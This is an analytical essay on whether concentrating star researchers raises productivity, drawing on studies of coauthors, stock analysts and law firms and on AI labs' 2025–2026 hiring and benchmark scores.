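Whether to pair stars with each other depends on whether a team performs closer to the level of its weakest member or its strongest. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied papers and patents and found that the impact of joint work is closer to the usual level of its weaker contributors than to that of its stronger ones.

This favours gathering. If, for example, a pair's output is the square root of the product of its members' ratings, it is always nearer the lower rating. Two researchers rated 0.9 and two rated 0.5 would then produce a total of 1.40 in matched pairs and 1.34 in mixed pairs, so matching would produce about 4% more. As in Bonhomme's research on economists and inventors, though, some of the apparent benefit could arise because people save their best ideas for their best partners.

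The size of a team may affect what kind of work it does. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied millions of papers, patents and software projects. As Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, summarise their results, small teams tended to produce disruptive ideas and large teams incremental ones. The measure of disruption depends on what later papers cite:

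disruption = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its sources, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the sources. If 60 papers cite a work without its sources, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the sources, the work scores 0.4. A high score means later researchers no longer felt the need to cite the earlier research.

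In Zhao and colleagues' own data on 141,550 papers from PLOS journals, the difference is modest. Each extra author was associated with about 3% more citations and a fall of about 0.4 percentiles in disruptiveness, so a team of twelve would rank only about 4 percentiles below a team of two in disruptiveness. This slightly supports Zuckerberg's preference for small research groups, but it doesn't imply that labs should be small, because a large lab can contain many small teams.

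Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how many "thought leaders" a scientific team should have. They defined a thought leader as any author whom the paper's contribution statement credited with having "conceived and designed the experiments". On the average paper, 54% of authors were thought leaders, so most thought leaders can't have been stars. The researchers fitted a parabola and found that citations peaked when thought leaders made up 70% of a team. They concluded that a higher share does harm, much as Swaab and colleagues had concluded about sports teams.

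They answered the usual objection to fitting a parabola by pointing out that 39,040 of their teams were beyond the peak. That is a reassuring amount of data, but they did not run the two-lines test, so citations may have levelled off rather than fallen. Even on the fitted curve, teams made up entirely of thought leaders received only about 1.4% fewer citations than teams at the peak. Adding the curved term raised the share of variation that the model explained from 15.31% to only 15.32%.

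Zhao and colleagues also matched teams that were similar in size, field, experience and other respects but had different shares of thought leaders. The average paper in the data received about 20 citations in five years.

| Shares of thought leaders compared | Matched pairs | Extra citations for the higher share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% and at most 50% | 35,063 | 0.49 | 0.15 to 0.83 |
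| Above 60% and at most 40% | 21,287 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.19 |
| Above 70% and at most 30% | 10,462 | 0.76 | 0.14 to 1.37 |
| Above 80% and at most 20% | 4,186 | 0.86 | −0.12 to 1.84 |
| Above 90% and at most 10% | 234 | −0.64 | −4.46 to 3.17 |

None of these comparisons tests the supposed decline, because none matches teams near 70% with teams near 100%. In the first four rows, teams with more thought leaders did slightly better. The last row has so few pairs that its negative figure means little.

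In the comparison around 50%, teams with more thought leaders also produced work that was 2.4 percentiles less disruptive. But Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, found that teams in which more members had leading roles produced more novel and more disruptive papers, even when they compared the same scientist on different teams. They defined leading roles more broadly, to include supervising and writing. They trained a model on 89,575 statements about authors' contributions and used it to estimate authors' roles on 16.4 million other papers. These estimates contain errors, while Zhao and colleagues relied on reported roles from a single publisher. Neither study established what caused the differences, so there is no good basis yet for advising a lab on how many team members should lead.

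### Companies that hire the students of leading AI scientists

In *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified about 2,000 leading AI scientists, roughly the top 0.2% by h-index in each of ten subfields, and traced about 22,000 of their former students and postdocs in the United States. They then compared each listed American company's total factor productivity (how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital) with the number of these former students and postdocs it had hired.

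The paper's abstract reports productivity gains of 8–13% at companies that hire elite graduates. The detailed results support a narrower claim, that doubling the number of such hires raises productivity by a reported 6.2–13%. Even that range is slightly too high, because the coefficients of 0.062 to 0.13 are elasticities. Doubling the number of hires multiplies output by 2 raised to that power, a gain of about 4–9%.

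At the top of that range, a company that went from 10 elite graduates to 20 would produce 9% more, but it would need another 20 to gain 9% again. With its other resources fixed, these are steeply diminishing returns. The paper's table gives a smaller coefficient for information services, the sector most like a frontier lab, than for manufacturing (0.086 versus 0.130), although its text describes the gains in information services as particularly large.

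Baviskar and colleagues also conclude that the largest technology firms have not hired a disproportionate share of these graduates, who work in a wide range of industries. But among graduates working in industry, the share at these firms rose from about 10% in 2010 to 20.9% in 2023.

We can learn little from these results about gathering stars in a frontier lab. A student of a famous scientist isn't necessarily a star, and the data excluded private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A manufacturer that hires its first few AI experts may benefit because it can start using methods that are well known elsewhere, but a frontier lab already has those methods and needs new ones. Companies may also hire more of these graduates because they expect to grow. The researchers tried to strengthen the causal case by tracking productivity before and after a company's first AI patent, but that tests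 the effect of patenting rather than hiring. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't definitively establish causation.

### From coauthors to frontier labs

Studies of scientists who lost coauthors give a rough estimate of how much more two partners produce together than apart. If each would lose 12.5–16.5% of their output without the other, as in Waldinger's estimates, they produce about 14–20% more together. The 5–8% loss after a star's death implies a gain of about 5–9%, if the star would have lost the same share of output without the coauthor.

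These figures are probably too high even for a pair, because they count some joint papers once for each author, and because the two scientists might have found other partners if they had never met. The figures also can't be scaled up to a lab. None of these studies measured what a tenth star adds to a group of nine, and diminishing returns to coauthors suggest that the surplus doesn't keep growing at the same rate.

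The effect on the whole field also depends on the collaborations that end. When a researcher leaves one secretive lab for another, joint work with former colleagues stops almost as completely as it would after a death. If 20 former colleagues each lose 5% of their output and 20 equally productive new ones each gain 5%, the field is no better off. Gathering researchers speeds up the field only if the new partnerships raise output more than the old ones did, for example because the new partners work on more similar problems.

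Papers and patents are also an imperfect measure of progress in AI. Frontier labs keep many of their most valuable methods secret, so their publications could decline while their research sped up. Citations partly reflect fame, so losing a well-known coauthor can make someone's work look worse than it is. A fault in a training run can waste weeks of a lab's computing time but would hardly show in its publication count.

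The academic evidence applies best to the early stage of AI research, when a few people develop an idea and test it cheaply, and least to large training runs, where hundreds of people may work on one model.

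## Whether stars perform as well after changing employers

Most stars already have good jobs, so a lab that wants to gather them has to hire them away from other labs, based on what they achieved there. Portability is how much of a person's performance carries over to a new employer. If it is low, the lab has paid for past results that the researcher can't repeat, and each move makes AI research as a whole less productive.

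The best-known evidence comes from *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), which followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Boris Groysberg of Harvard Business School also led the Wall Street study of how many stars a department should have. A star again meant an analyst in *Institutional Investor*'s ranking, which lists the top four in each industry. Fewer than 5% of American analysts made the list in 1996.

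Changing employers should affect these analysts' performance unusually little, because most work in the New York area, and after a move they cover the same companies for the same clients. In Morris's interview *Boris Groysberg*, Groysberg compared changing banks to taking a different subway train. Of the people his team interviewed on Wall Street, 85% thought an analyst's performance didn't depend on the employer.

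The stars' performance fell by about 20% on average after they moved, and five years later it still hadn't returned to its old level. Results varied a lot, though, and only 46% of the movers did poorly in their first year. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that the result depended on the new employer. The table combines its findings with the share of each kind of move, taken from the 2004 article.

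| New employer's capabilities | Share of moves | Performance after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 18% | No significant decline |
| Similar | 57% | A decline that lasted two years |
| Worse | About 25% | The steepest decline |

Company also mattered. Analysts who moved alone were among those who declined most, while those who brought teammates had no significant decline.

### What a star leaves behind

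An analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told Groysberg and colleagues about spending three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill would have found in under an hour. Other analysts missed routines and people, such as the committee at Lehman Brothers that helped analysts test their research, and the strong sales team at Sanford C. Bernstein that took analysts' recommendations to clients and brought back the clients' decisions. A newcomer also has to learn which colleagues to ask for help and then earn their trust, which is difficult if they resent the newcomer's pay and withhold information.

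These losses may explain some of the 20% even if the quality of the research didn't decline. The investors who vote in the ranking judge analysts on service and accessibility as well as on estimates and stock selection, so an analyst who moves to a bank with a weak sales force could write reports as good as before and still get fewer votes.

According to The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?*, Groysberg and his coauthors found that wide receivers in American football, who have to coordinate complicated plays with teammates, did worse after changing teams than receivers who stayed. Punters, who kick the ball and rely little on teammates, did no worse after moving than punters who stayed. By this logic, a researcher who invents algorithms alone should lose less performance after changing employers than one who runs large training runs.

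Stars' performance declined the most when their new banks hired them to start a business or strengthen an existing team. Those who replaced someone who had left did not decline, which Groysberg and colleagues thought was because they filled an empty role and could use resources that were already there. Hiring researchers for a new superintelligence lab is more like hiring stars to start a business.

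Hiring a star's whole team could help the star perform as well after a move, and AI companies have done something similar. eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division* reported that Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta together. But the Wall Street teams included salespeople, traders and other analysts, so the star kept a supporting staff with different skills. A lab that wanted the same benefit might have to hire the engineers who kept a star's experiments running, not just other stars.

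Group moves can also fail. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 professionals to County NatWest Securities. Most of the stars left within two years because they couldn't rebuild their business. Teammates may also be more willing to follow a star to a promising employer, in which case the employer may explain some of the success of group moves.

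Even a successful group move does little to answer whether gathering stars raises output, because it mostly preserves partnerships that already existed.

### Whether the decline is just luck running out

Suppose a researcher's output averages 10 units a year, but luck moves it between 8 and 12. A lab that hires this researcher after a 12-unit year should expect 10 units the next year, a fall of 17%. That is close to the fall on Wall Street, even though the move did no harm. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Gelman (2018) discussed how it still causes errors in published research.

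Some of the examples in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* are weak because the analysts were already ranked first, so their rank could only stay the same or fall. James Cunningham was the top-ranked analyst of specialty chemicals for four years and fell to third after changing banks. Paul Mlotok fell from first to third in international oil.

The portability studies partly account for luck by comparing stars who moved with stars who stayed, whose luck should also run out. This works only if both groups had been equally lucky. If banks make their offers just after an analyst's best year, the movers' performance would drop more than the stayers' even if they hadn't moved.

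Using data from 1994 to 2009, Fang and Yasuda (2013) found in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?* that ranked analysts' recommendations earned investors more than other analysts' did, both before and after the ranked analysts were elected. Luck therefore can't be the whole explanation for star status. But skilled people can still have unusually good years, and those may be the years when rivals notice them.

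The pattern of the declines is better evidence that moving hurts performance. From the third year on, analysts who had moved between similar banks performed as well as those who had stayed. If their decline had only been the end of a lucky year, they would have had no reason to recover. Luck also doesn't explain why analysts who moved with teammates avoided the decline, unless banks chose more carefully when they hired whole teams. Moving probably hurts performance, but the 20% figure is likely to overstate the effect because it compares analysts with their own earlier performance, which may have been partly luck.

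The current employer also usually knows more about a star than the bidder does, so it can match the offers for people it expects to do well and let the others go. Fortune (2025) published a commentary on Meta arguing that companies that poach stars often get them after their peak. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that none of the company's "best people" had accepted Meta's offers. Altman had an obvious reason to say so, but if it was true, any disappointing results at Meta would partly reflect which researchers OpenAI had managed to keep.

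Groysberg and Nanda found some support for this in Wall Street data from the same period. Star analysts were less likely than others to join another firm but more likely to start their own, and their ventures survived more often than those of non-stars. The people a rival recruits may therefore be a poor sample of the best in a field, some of whom prefer to stay or to found a company.

### What happens to the people already there

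A star who performs well can still be a bad hire if colleagues do worse. Prato and Ferraro (2018), in *Starstruck*, studied securities analysts whose employers hired someone new between 1996 and 2007. They measured roughly how much an investor would have made by following the existing analysts' recommendations. The higher the newcomer's past ranking, the more the existing analysts' results declined. The decline was smaller for high-ranking existing analysts than for low-ranking ones.

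Prato and Ferraro's explanation is that a star takes more resources from colleagues than the star's knowledge is worth to them. Only analysts with high status can defend their share of the budget and of management's attention. At an AI lab, the contested resource would be chips. If a lab promises a recruit many chips and doesn't buy more, other researchers have to run fewer experiments.

The newcomer's luck can't explain this result, because Prato and Ferraro measured the performance of the firm's existing analysts. Regression to the mean could still contribute if firms tended to hire stars after those analysts had done unusually well. But it would explain the pattern they found only if the effect were strongest at the firms that hired the most famous people.

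Do and Zhang, in *Peer Effects Among Financial Analysts*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same profession. They used 279,899 observations from 1994 to 2017, each covering one analyst's work on one company in one year. After a star joined a firm, the earnings forecasts of analysts already there became 5.6% more accurate than those of analysts at firms where no star had come or gone. The odds that the analysts already there would become stars themselves rose by 33%, which would raise a 5% chance to about 6.5%.

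Do and Zhang checked in two ways whether the star caused the improvement. First, they predicted arrivals from the number of stars elsewhere who were at an age when analysts often move and had once worked with someone at the firm. These connections make an arrival more likely but shouldn't otherwise affect how well the firm's analysts forecast. The improvement remained in this analysis. Second, they tested whether analysts' performance was related to the arrival of a star in the following twelve months and found no significant link. This is evidence against regression to the mean, which would require unusually poor performance before the star came.

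The two studies used different measures, which may explain some of the conflict. An analyst might learn to forecast earnings by watching a star but lose the support needed to find good investments. Do and Zhang also controlled for changes in each firm's assets and number of analysts, but those controls wouldn't account for a star taking a larger share of a fixed budget. Neither result is strong enough to justify assuming that a star's new colleagues will generally gain or lose.

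Law firms are a third case. Claudia Gabbioneta, Daniel Muzio and John Mawdsley studied 2,700 star lawyers and their effect on the 100 largest British firms from 2000 to 2017. They used the Chambers & Partners directories, which rate lawyers and practice groups, both to define stars and to measure team quality. According to Legal Futures' *Hiring elite lawyers only works for law firms “with other stars”*, practice groups that hired a star performed 10% worse the following year than groups that hadn't.

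But when many of the group's existing lawyers were stars, performance swung by 162%, from negative to positive. If that swing is relative to the usual 10% loss, a group would go from 10% below its comparison to about 6% above. The figure can't mean that service became 162% better. The researchers suggested that newcomers adapt more willingly when the move is a step up, and that established stars feel less threatened.

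Another result from the same research is less encouraging for advocates of gathering. Legal Futures' *Hiring star lawyers “can lower quality of service”* reported that the harm was greater at firms with many other high-quality teams. Muzio thought a star hire might upset the balance of power between teams. A lab that builds one excellent group could therefore cause conflict between that group and several others.

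Regression to the mean could distort the law-firm results in either direction. Muzio said that some firms hire stars in a panic about losing clients. If a group had only had an unlucky year, it would recover anyway and make the hire look good. If it was in real decline, the star might get the blame, which makes it hard to interpret the finding that stars can make declining groups worse.

Do and Zhang's results conflict with the law-firm research on where a star helps most. In their data, a star's arrival raised existing analysts' odds of becoming stars by 110% at firms with few stars but barely changed them (−1%) at firms with many. Both findings could be correct, since the analyst data mostly measure what individuals learn, while the law-firm data measure how well a group serves its clients. A team of stars may learn little from another star and still work well with one.

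The Economist cites a study of American biotech firms by Rebecca Kehoe and Daniel Tzabbar, in which collaborative stars made their colleagues more productive. *Learning by Hiring* (Slavova, Fosfuri and De Castro, 2016) points to evidence that star scientists from a distant technical field can transform the abilities of existing staff, especially where people talk and share knowledge. This is another reason for an AI lab to prefer stars whose skills differ from those of its current staff.

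### How portable AI researchers are likely to be

AI researchers have some advantages over the analysts. Frontier labs train broadly similar models and use much of the same open-source software, so a researcher who can diagnose a failing training run at one lab can probably do it at another. Recruits also know which experiments worked and which failed at their old lab.

A recruit's knowledge of a rival lab's methods and results loses value with time. A recruit may save the new lab months by warning it about an approach that failed, but that warning helps only once, and methods soon go out of date. A star researcher could therefore look most impressive just after the move, when star analysts performed worst. A lab that judged its recruits after six months might mistake the benefit of this knowledge for lasting ability.

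Researchers who leave a frontier lab also can't lawfully take its code for coordinating thousands of chips, its training data and tests, or its years of records from earlier runs. Some have never worked without these resources, and researchers may depend on them even more than an analyst depends on a bank's spreadsheets and sales force.

Computing power makes it harder to say which moves are upward. Someone who joins a lab with more chips gains better resources, which helped analysts avoid a decline in performance, but the lab may have worse software and less experience building leading models. Meta offered recruits abundant computing power but was hiring to catch up with its rivals, so its recruits may have moved up in one respect and down in another. The Economist considered it a gamble to hire stars to catch up, because stars do best when they join a stronger organisation.

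It also said AI might be an exception because the latest knowledge is especially valuable, a few people can have a large effect, and a new lab has fewer existing employees to disappoint. Fortune reported in September 2025 that Meta had placed many of its new experts in a separate core team called TBD Lab. Separation may reduce friction, but it also gives Meta's other researchers less chance to learn from the newcomers.

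Groysberg was sceptical about Meta's approach to its superintelligence unit, which had about 50 people at the time. In an article carried by Magzter, he rejected the belief in Silicon Valley and on Wall Street that magic happens when a company puts the most capable people together. He said the result in many cases is "a lot of jealousy, backstabbing, sabotage". This was a general warning from his earlier research, not a finding about Meta.

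Boekhorst, Basir and Malhotra (2024) propose that existing staff ask whether a star newcomer succeeded through ability or through luck and other outside factors. Colleagues may be particularly doubtful about a recruit known for a model that hundreds of people helped to build. The paper offers a theory rather than data, but it suggests that a lab should give recruits an early chance to show what they can do themselves.

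A new employer could reduce the drop in a star's performance by preparing for the move. Only three of the 24 banks that Groysberg and colleagues studied in depth managed to integrate the stars they hired. One was Goldman Sachs, whose other departments began building up their work in a star's area before the star arrived. An AI lab could have engineers, data and chips ready on a researcher's first day.

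How long recruits stay is just as important. Suppose a star who produced 10 units a year loses 20% for two years after a move and then recovers, but gains 14% throughout from better collaborators, the low end of Waldinger's estimate from physicists and chemists. The star would produce about 9.1 units a year for the first two years and 11.4 a year after that. The total would be 29.6 units after three years, compared with 30 for staying put, and 52.4 after five years, compared with 50. The percentages come from very different professions, so the exact break-even point is unreliable, but short stays make gathering researchers less worthwhile. On Wall Street, 36% of star analysts left their new bank within three years, and another 29% left in the next two.

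## What happened when AI companies gathered stars

In 2025, Meta tried to fill a new lab with star researchers within a few months. This is the closest thing to an experiment on gathering such researchers at the frontier of AI. Test scores are available for Meta's models from before and after the hiring, and for models from the rivals it hired from. Other companies brought stars together more slowly, or with far fewer chips.

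### Meta's hiring in the summer of 2025

Meta paid roughly $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. According to *All at One Company*, a newsletter essay about Anthropic's recruiting, Meta's main purpose was to hire Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune reported that Meta signed four OpenAI researchers in late June, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. A month later, Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* that more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit within two months.

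Some of these people had experience that Meta needed. Zhao was one of just over 20 "foundational researchers" on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Yu had led research on its successors o3 and o4-mini, and had earlier co-led the multimodal work on Google's Gemini, according to the Chinese technology-news report *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (智东西, 2026). Zuckerberg contacted candidates personally and promised them unlimited computing power.

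In July, Zuckerberg named Zhao the new lab's chief scientist, reporting to Wang. Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had led the science "from day one" and that Meta was now making the role formal. Naming a clear lead scientist is one way to settle disputes over rank. But Yann LeCun, who had been at Meta for more than a decade, kept the title of chief scientist at FAIR, the company's older research group. He now reported to Wang too. LeCun later left after clashing with the leadership over the direction of research. The new reporting line may have contributed, but the disagreement was deep enough that he might have left anyway.

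The reports about pay are less reliable than those about who joined. Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to accounts of an internal meeting, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied this, saying that a few leadership jobs came with packages of about that size but nobody would get $100 million just for signing. They therefore disagreed mainly about the form of the payment. 智东西 also cites a *Wired* report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, with $100 million in the first year. It guesses that Yu received one of the nine-figure packages but gives no evidence.

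Such packages were exceptional even at Meta. Its AI engineers reportedly earned from $186,000 to $3.2 million a year, compared with $212,000 to $2.5 million at OpenAI.

The largest reported offer, more than $1 billion over several years, went to someone at Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. *All at One Company* says that this person and everyone else Meta approached there refused, and treats their refusal as proof that money can't buy the best people. However, at least one person there eventually accepted an offer. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, says Tulloch came to Meta from Thinking Machines and describes him as one of the highest-paid employees in the technology industry.

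### How far Meta caught up

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work into a score called the Intelligence Index. The company is independent of Meta, although Meta gave it early access to several models.

Meta's last model before the hiring, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 18 on this index. The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, scored 52 in April 2026, about nine months after the lab was founded, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). The best rival models scored about 57, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the rankings from early June. Meta's gap with the leaders shrank from about 39 points to 5 in one release.

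Meta's researchers had not been as far behind as the 39 points imply. Llama 4 was a year old by then and was not a reasoning model, while Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes the new model as one. Any competent lab that released a model in April 2026 could have used methods that had spread through the industry since Llama 4. By June, seven other companies, including Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi, had models that scored above 52.

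The table continues the comparison after April. Artificial Analysis reported the scores for July, August and September in *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The October scores come from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). For November, the table compares a score from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) with the top score in late October, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

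| 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Leading model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 5 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 5 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 |
| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 15 |

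Artificial Analysis changed the index several times during the year, so scores in different rows aren't comparable. But its September report gives scores for the summer's models on a single version. Meta's July model was 9 points behind the July leader, its August model 6 points behind the August leader, and its September model 5 points behind, so Meta was catching up over the summer. Its September model scored one point less than Claude Fable 5, the leader in July, which put Meta about two months behind.

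The 15-point gap in November has several causes. One is that the last row uses a different model. Meta released two models in October, and the November figure is for plain Muse Wonder. The other, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 but is available only to subscribers to Meta's coding tool.

The index had also become much harder. A preview version of Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September, but Artificial Analysis' regularly updated page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, now gives that version 37. Rivals' older models fell too. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 57 in the spring to 30 by the end of September.

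Even so, Meta's models seem to have lost more than the leaders' models when the index changed. Between the spring and July versions, GPT-5.4 fell from 57 to 51 while the first Muse Spark fell from 52 to 43, widening the gap from 5 points to 8. When Artificial Analysis introduced its current version in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. If Artificial Analysis tested Muse Wonder Full on that version, the model scored at most 50, which would put it at least 8 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 2 points two weeks earlier.

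Meta may have tuned its models to the better-known tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had given private questions more weight in newer versions of the index to prevent gaming. But Muse Wonder beat Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that also uses private questions. Meta's models may instead be better at office work than at the difficult coding and science tasks that now count for half of the index.

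Meta has done better on cost. Muse Ember, its small model from November, matched Claude Haiku 5.5's score of 36 for $0.14 per task, about a third of Haiku's cost. Part of this difference could come from Meta choosing to charge less rather than from better research.

In about a year, Meta went from having no competitive model to having one near the frontier, at least on the tests of the time. The recruits probably deserve some of the credit, since people who had helped build OpenAI's reasoning models were well placed to help Meta build its own. But several labs had built reasoning models without hiring them, and much of the know-how they brought already existed elsewhere. Meta's progress is good evidence that a rich company can catch up partly by hiring, but weak evidence that the recruits produced more together than they would have apart. Meta could have caught up even if each of them had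 worked no better than before.

### What the departures show

Meta had trouble keeping some of its recruits. Ruoming Pang, who had run the team behind Apple's foundation models, had moved to OpenAI by February 2026. Yu announced in August 2026, after 14 months at Meta, that he was leaving to start a company. He had helped set up TBD Lab, Meta's core research team, and had worked on Muse Spark and on its image and video models. Albergotti's single unnamed source said that Tulloch, who also worked in TBD Lab, was leaving in September and had waited until Meta launched its new models.

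Yu was one of eleven key people Zuckerberg named in the memo announcing the lab, so Meta had lost at least 9% of that group within about 13 months. The real figure could be higher, because the press may not report the departures of less famous researchers. It would have to be much higher to seem unusual compared with the turnover of star analysts on Wall Street.

Meta also kept hiring. In August 2026 it recruited Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). This was his third move in about two years. If each new job brings a period of lower output, as it did for stock analysts, someone who moves this often may be less productive for much of that time.

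Yu and Tulloch seem to have stayed long enough to finish something. Meta kept what they had built, and the next team could improve it, but the company lost their judgement about future models and any knowledge they hadn't passed on to colleagues. Muse Wonder came out only two months after Yu's announcement and one month after the report about Tulloch. Most of the work on it must have come earlier, so their leaving can't explain much about its scores.

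OpenAI is a better test of what a lab loses when researchers leave, because more time has passed since Meta hired over a dozen of its people. Nine months later, in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shared first place on the index with models from Google and Anthropic, according to the Chinese business-news article *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026). OpenAI might have been clearly ahead if those researchers had stayed, but it stayed in the leading group without them, perhaps because it had enough other good people or replaced the ones who left. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, for example, according to Axios, although most are presumably not stars.

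If OpenAI lost little and Meta gained a lot, the moves added to total progress under the accounting rule. An index isn't enough to confirm this, because Meta could gain 34 points just by using methods OpenAI already had.

### Anthropic's founders and later recruits

Anthropic's founders had already worked together at OpenAI, which they left in 2021. They included Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. Brown was the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. Kaplan had co-written the work on scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. According to *All at One Company*, the founders left because they thought safety should be the central engineering problem at an AI company, not a job for a side team.

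This start avoided several difficulties that Meta faced later. The founders knew each other's strengths, agreed about the purpose of the company and had a chief executive from their own group. They also had no existing staff to offend. On Wall Street, stars who moved with their teammates kept their performance better than those who moved alone, and Anthropic's founding resembles such a move. But the founders' success can't show what gathering them added, because OpenAI had already brought them together and founding Anthropic split that strong group in two.

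Later recruits joined an organisation that already worked. Among them were Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligent AI, and Niki Parmar, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026 to speed up research on future models by using its current model, Claude. Many of these people took the title "member of technical staff", including Peter Bailis, formerly chief technology officer at the software company Workday. Sharing a title removes one sign of rank, but people still know which colleagues are famous.

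Claude models led the index in every month from June to September, and again in November. *All at One Company* credits the company's talent density, but the timing doesn't support crediting the latest arrivals. Claude Opus 4.8 was already first in early June, weeks after Karpathy joined, and one new researcher can't have had much influence on a model so close to release.

Karpathy's own reasons suggest that a lab's progress also attracts star researchers. In March 2026, he said on a podcast that the judgement of someone outside a frontier lab would "inevitably start to drift", because outsiders can't see how the newest systems work. A researcher with this worry will choose a lab that is already near the front.

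The essay also contrasts Anthropic's recruits, who supposedly came for the mission, with Meta's, who came for money. But Anthropic's average pay is also very high, and its staff receive shares in a company valued at nearly $1 trillion. Axios reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Dario Amodei has worried about new people joining for the money. The founders took a much greater financial risk than someone who joined in 2026, so their motives are weak evidence of why recent recruits joined.

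Computing power is another obvious explanation for Anthropic's results. The company agreed to pay Elon Musk's xAI $1.25 billion a month until 2029 for all the computing capacity of one data centre near Memphis, on top of the support it gets from Amazon and Google. Anthropic also benefits from its own product, Claude, which now writes most of its code. Its engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research progress, but a lab with the best coding model may be able to stay ahead without better researchers.

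### Star start-ups with less computing power

Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence began with famous researchers but had far less money than the largest labs. At the price Anthropic pays xAI for the Memphis data centre, the $2 billion Thinking Machines had raised would cover less than two months' rent, and Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would cover less than three.

By the summer of 2026, four of Thinking Machines' co-founders had left within a year. The fourth was Lilian Weng, who said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, *The Information* reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve future AI. Weng's account suggests that star researchers can leave for reasons unrelated to chips, pay or quarrels. Founders also have to raise money and manage people, which may leave them less time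 for research.

Thinking Machines has produced models, but none at the frontier. In November 2026 its Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the index, when the leading models scored above 60. The comparison is unfair because Inkling 2 Mini is a small model that anyone can download. Artificial Analysis found that few models with a similar number of active parameters (the adjustable values a model uses at once) do better. The model is also a looped transformer, an unusual design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. A star team with limited chips may do best by looking for efficient designs like this, but that work would earn no credit in a ranking of the largest models.

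Tulloch and Metz both worked at Thinking Machines before joining Meta. The start-up had other well-known researchers but no model near the top of the index. At Meta, Tulloch was part of a team that came close to the top within about a year of forming. This suggests that the same researchers can achieve more on such tests with more resources, but it does not prove it, because the two companies also had different aims and neither man's own contribution is public.

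Safe Superintelligence is even harder to judge. Its first chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, its best-known founder, took over. No model from the company is among the leaders in any of these rankings. A lab that pursues one long research project and keeps its results private would look the same from outside whether the project was going well or badly.

### Google's losses and its return to first place

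Google gathered its researchers in April 2023 by merging its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Nobody had to change employer, so the researchers kept their access to Google's chips, software and data, and no rival lost anyone. Three years later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place on the index. That is far too long after the merger to credit it with the result, especially since ChatGPT's success had given Google a strong reason to put more money and chips into language models whether or not the groups merged.

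Google's losses in 2026 look more informative at first. In July, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. If star researchers determined which lab led, Google should have fallen back, but its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

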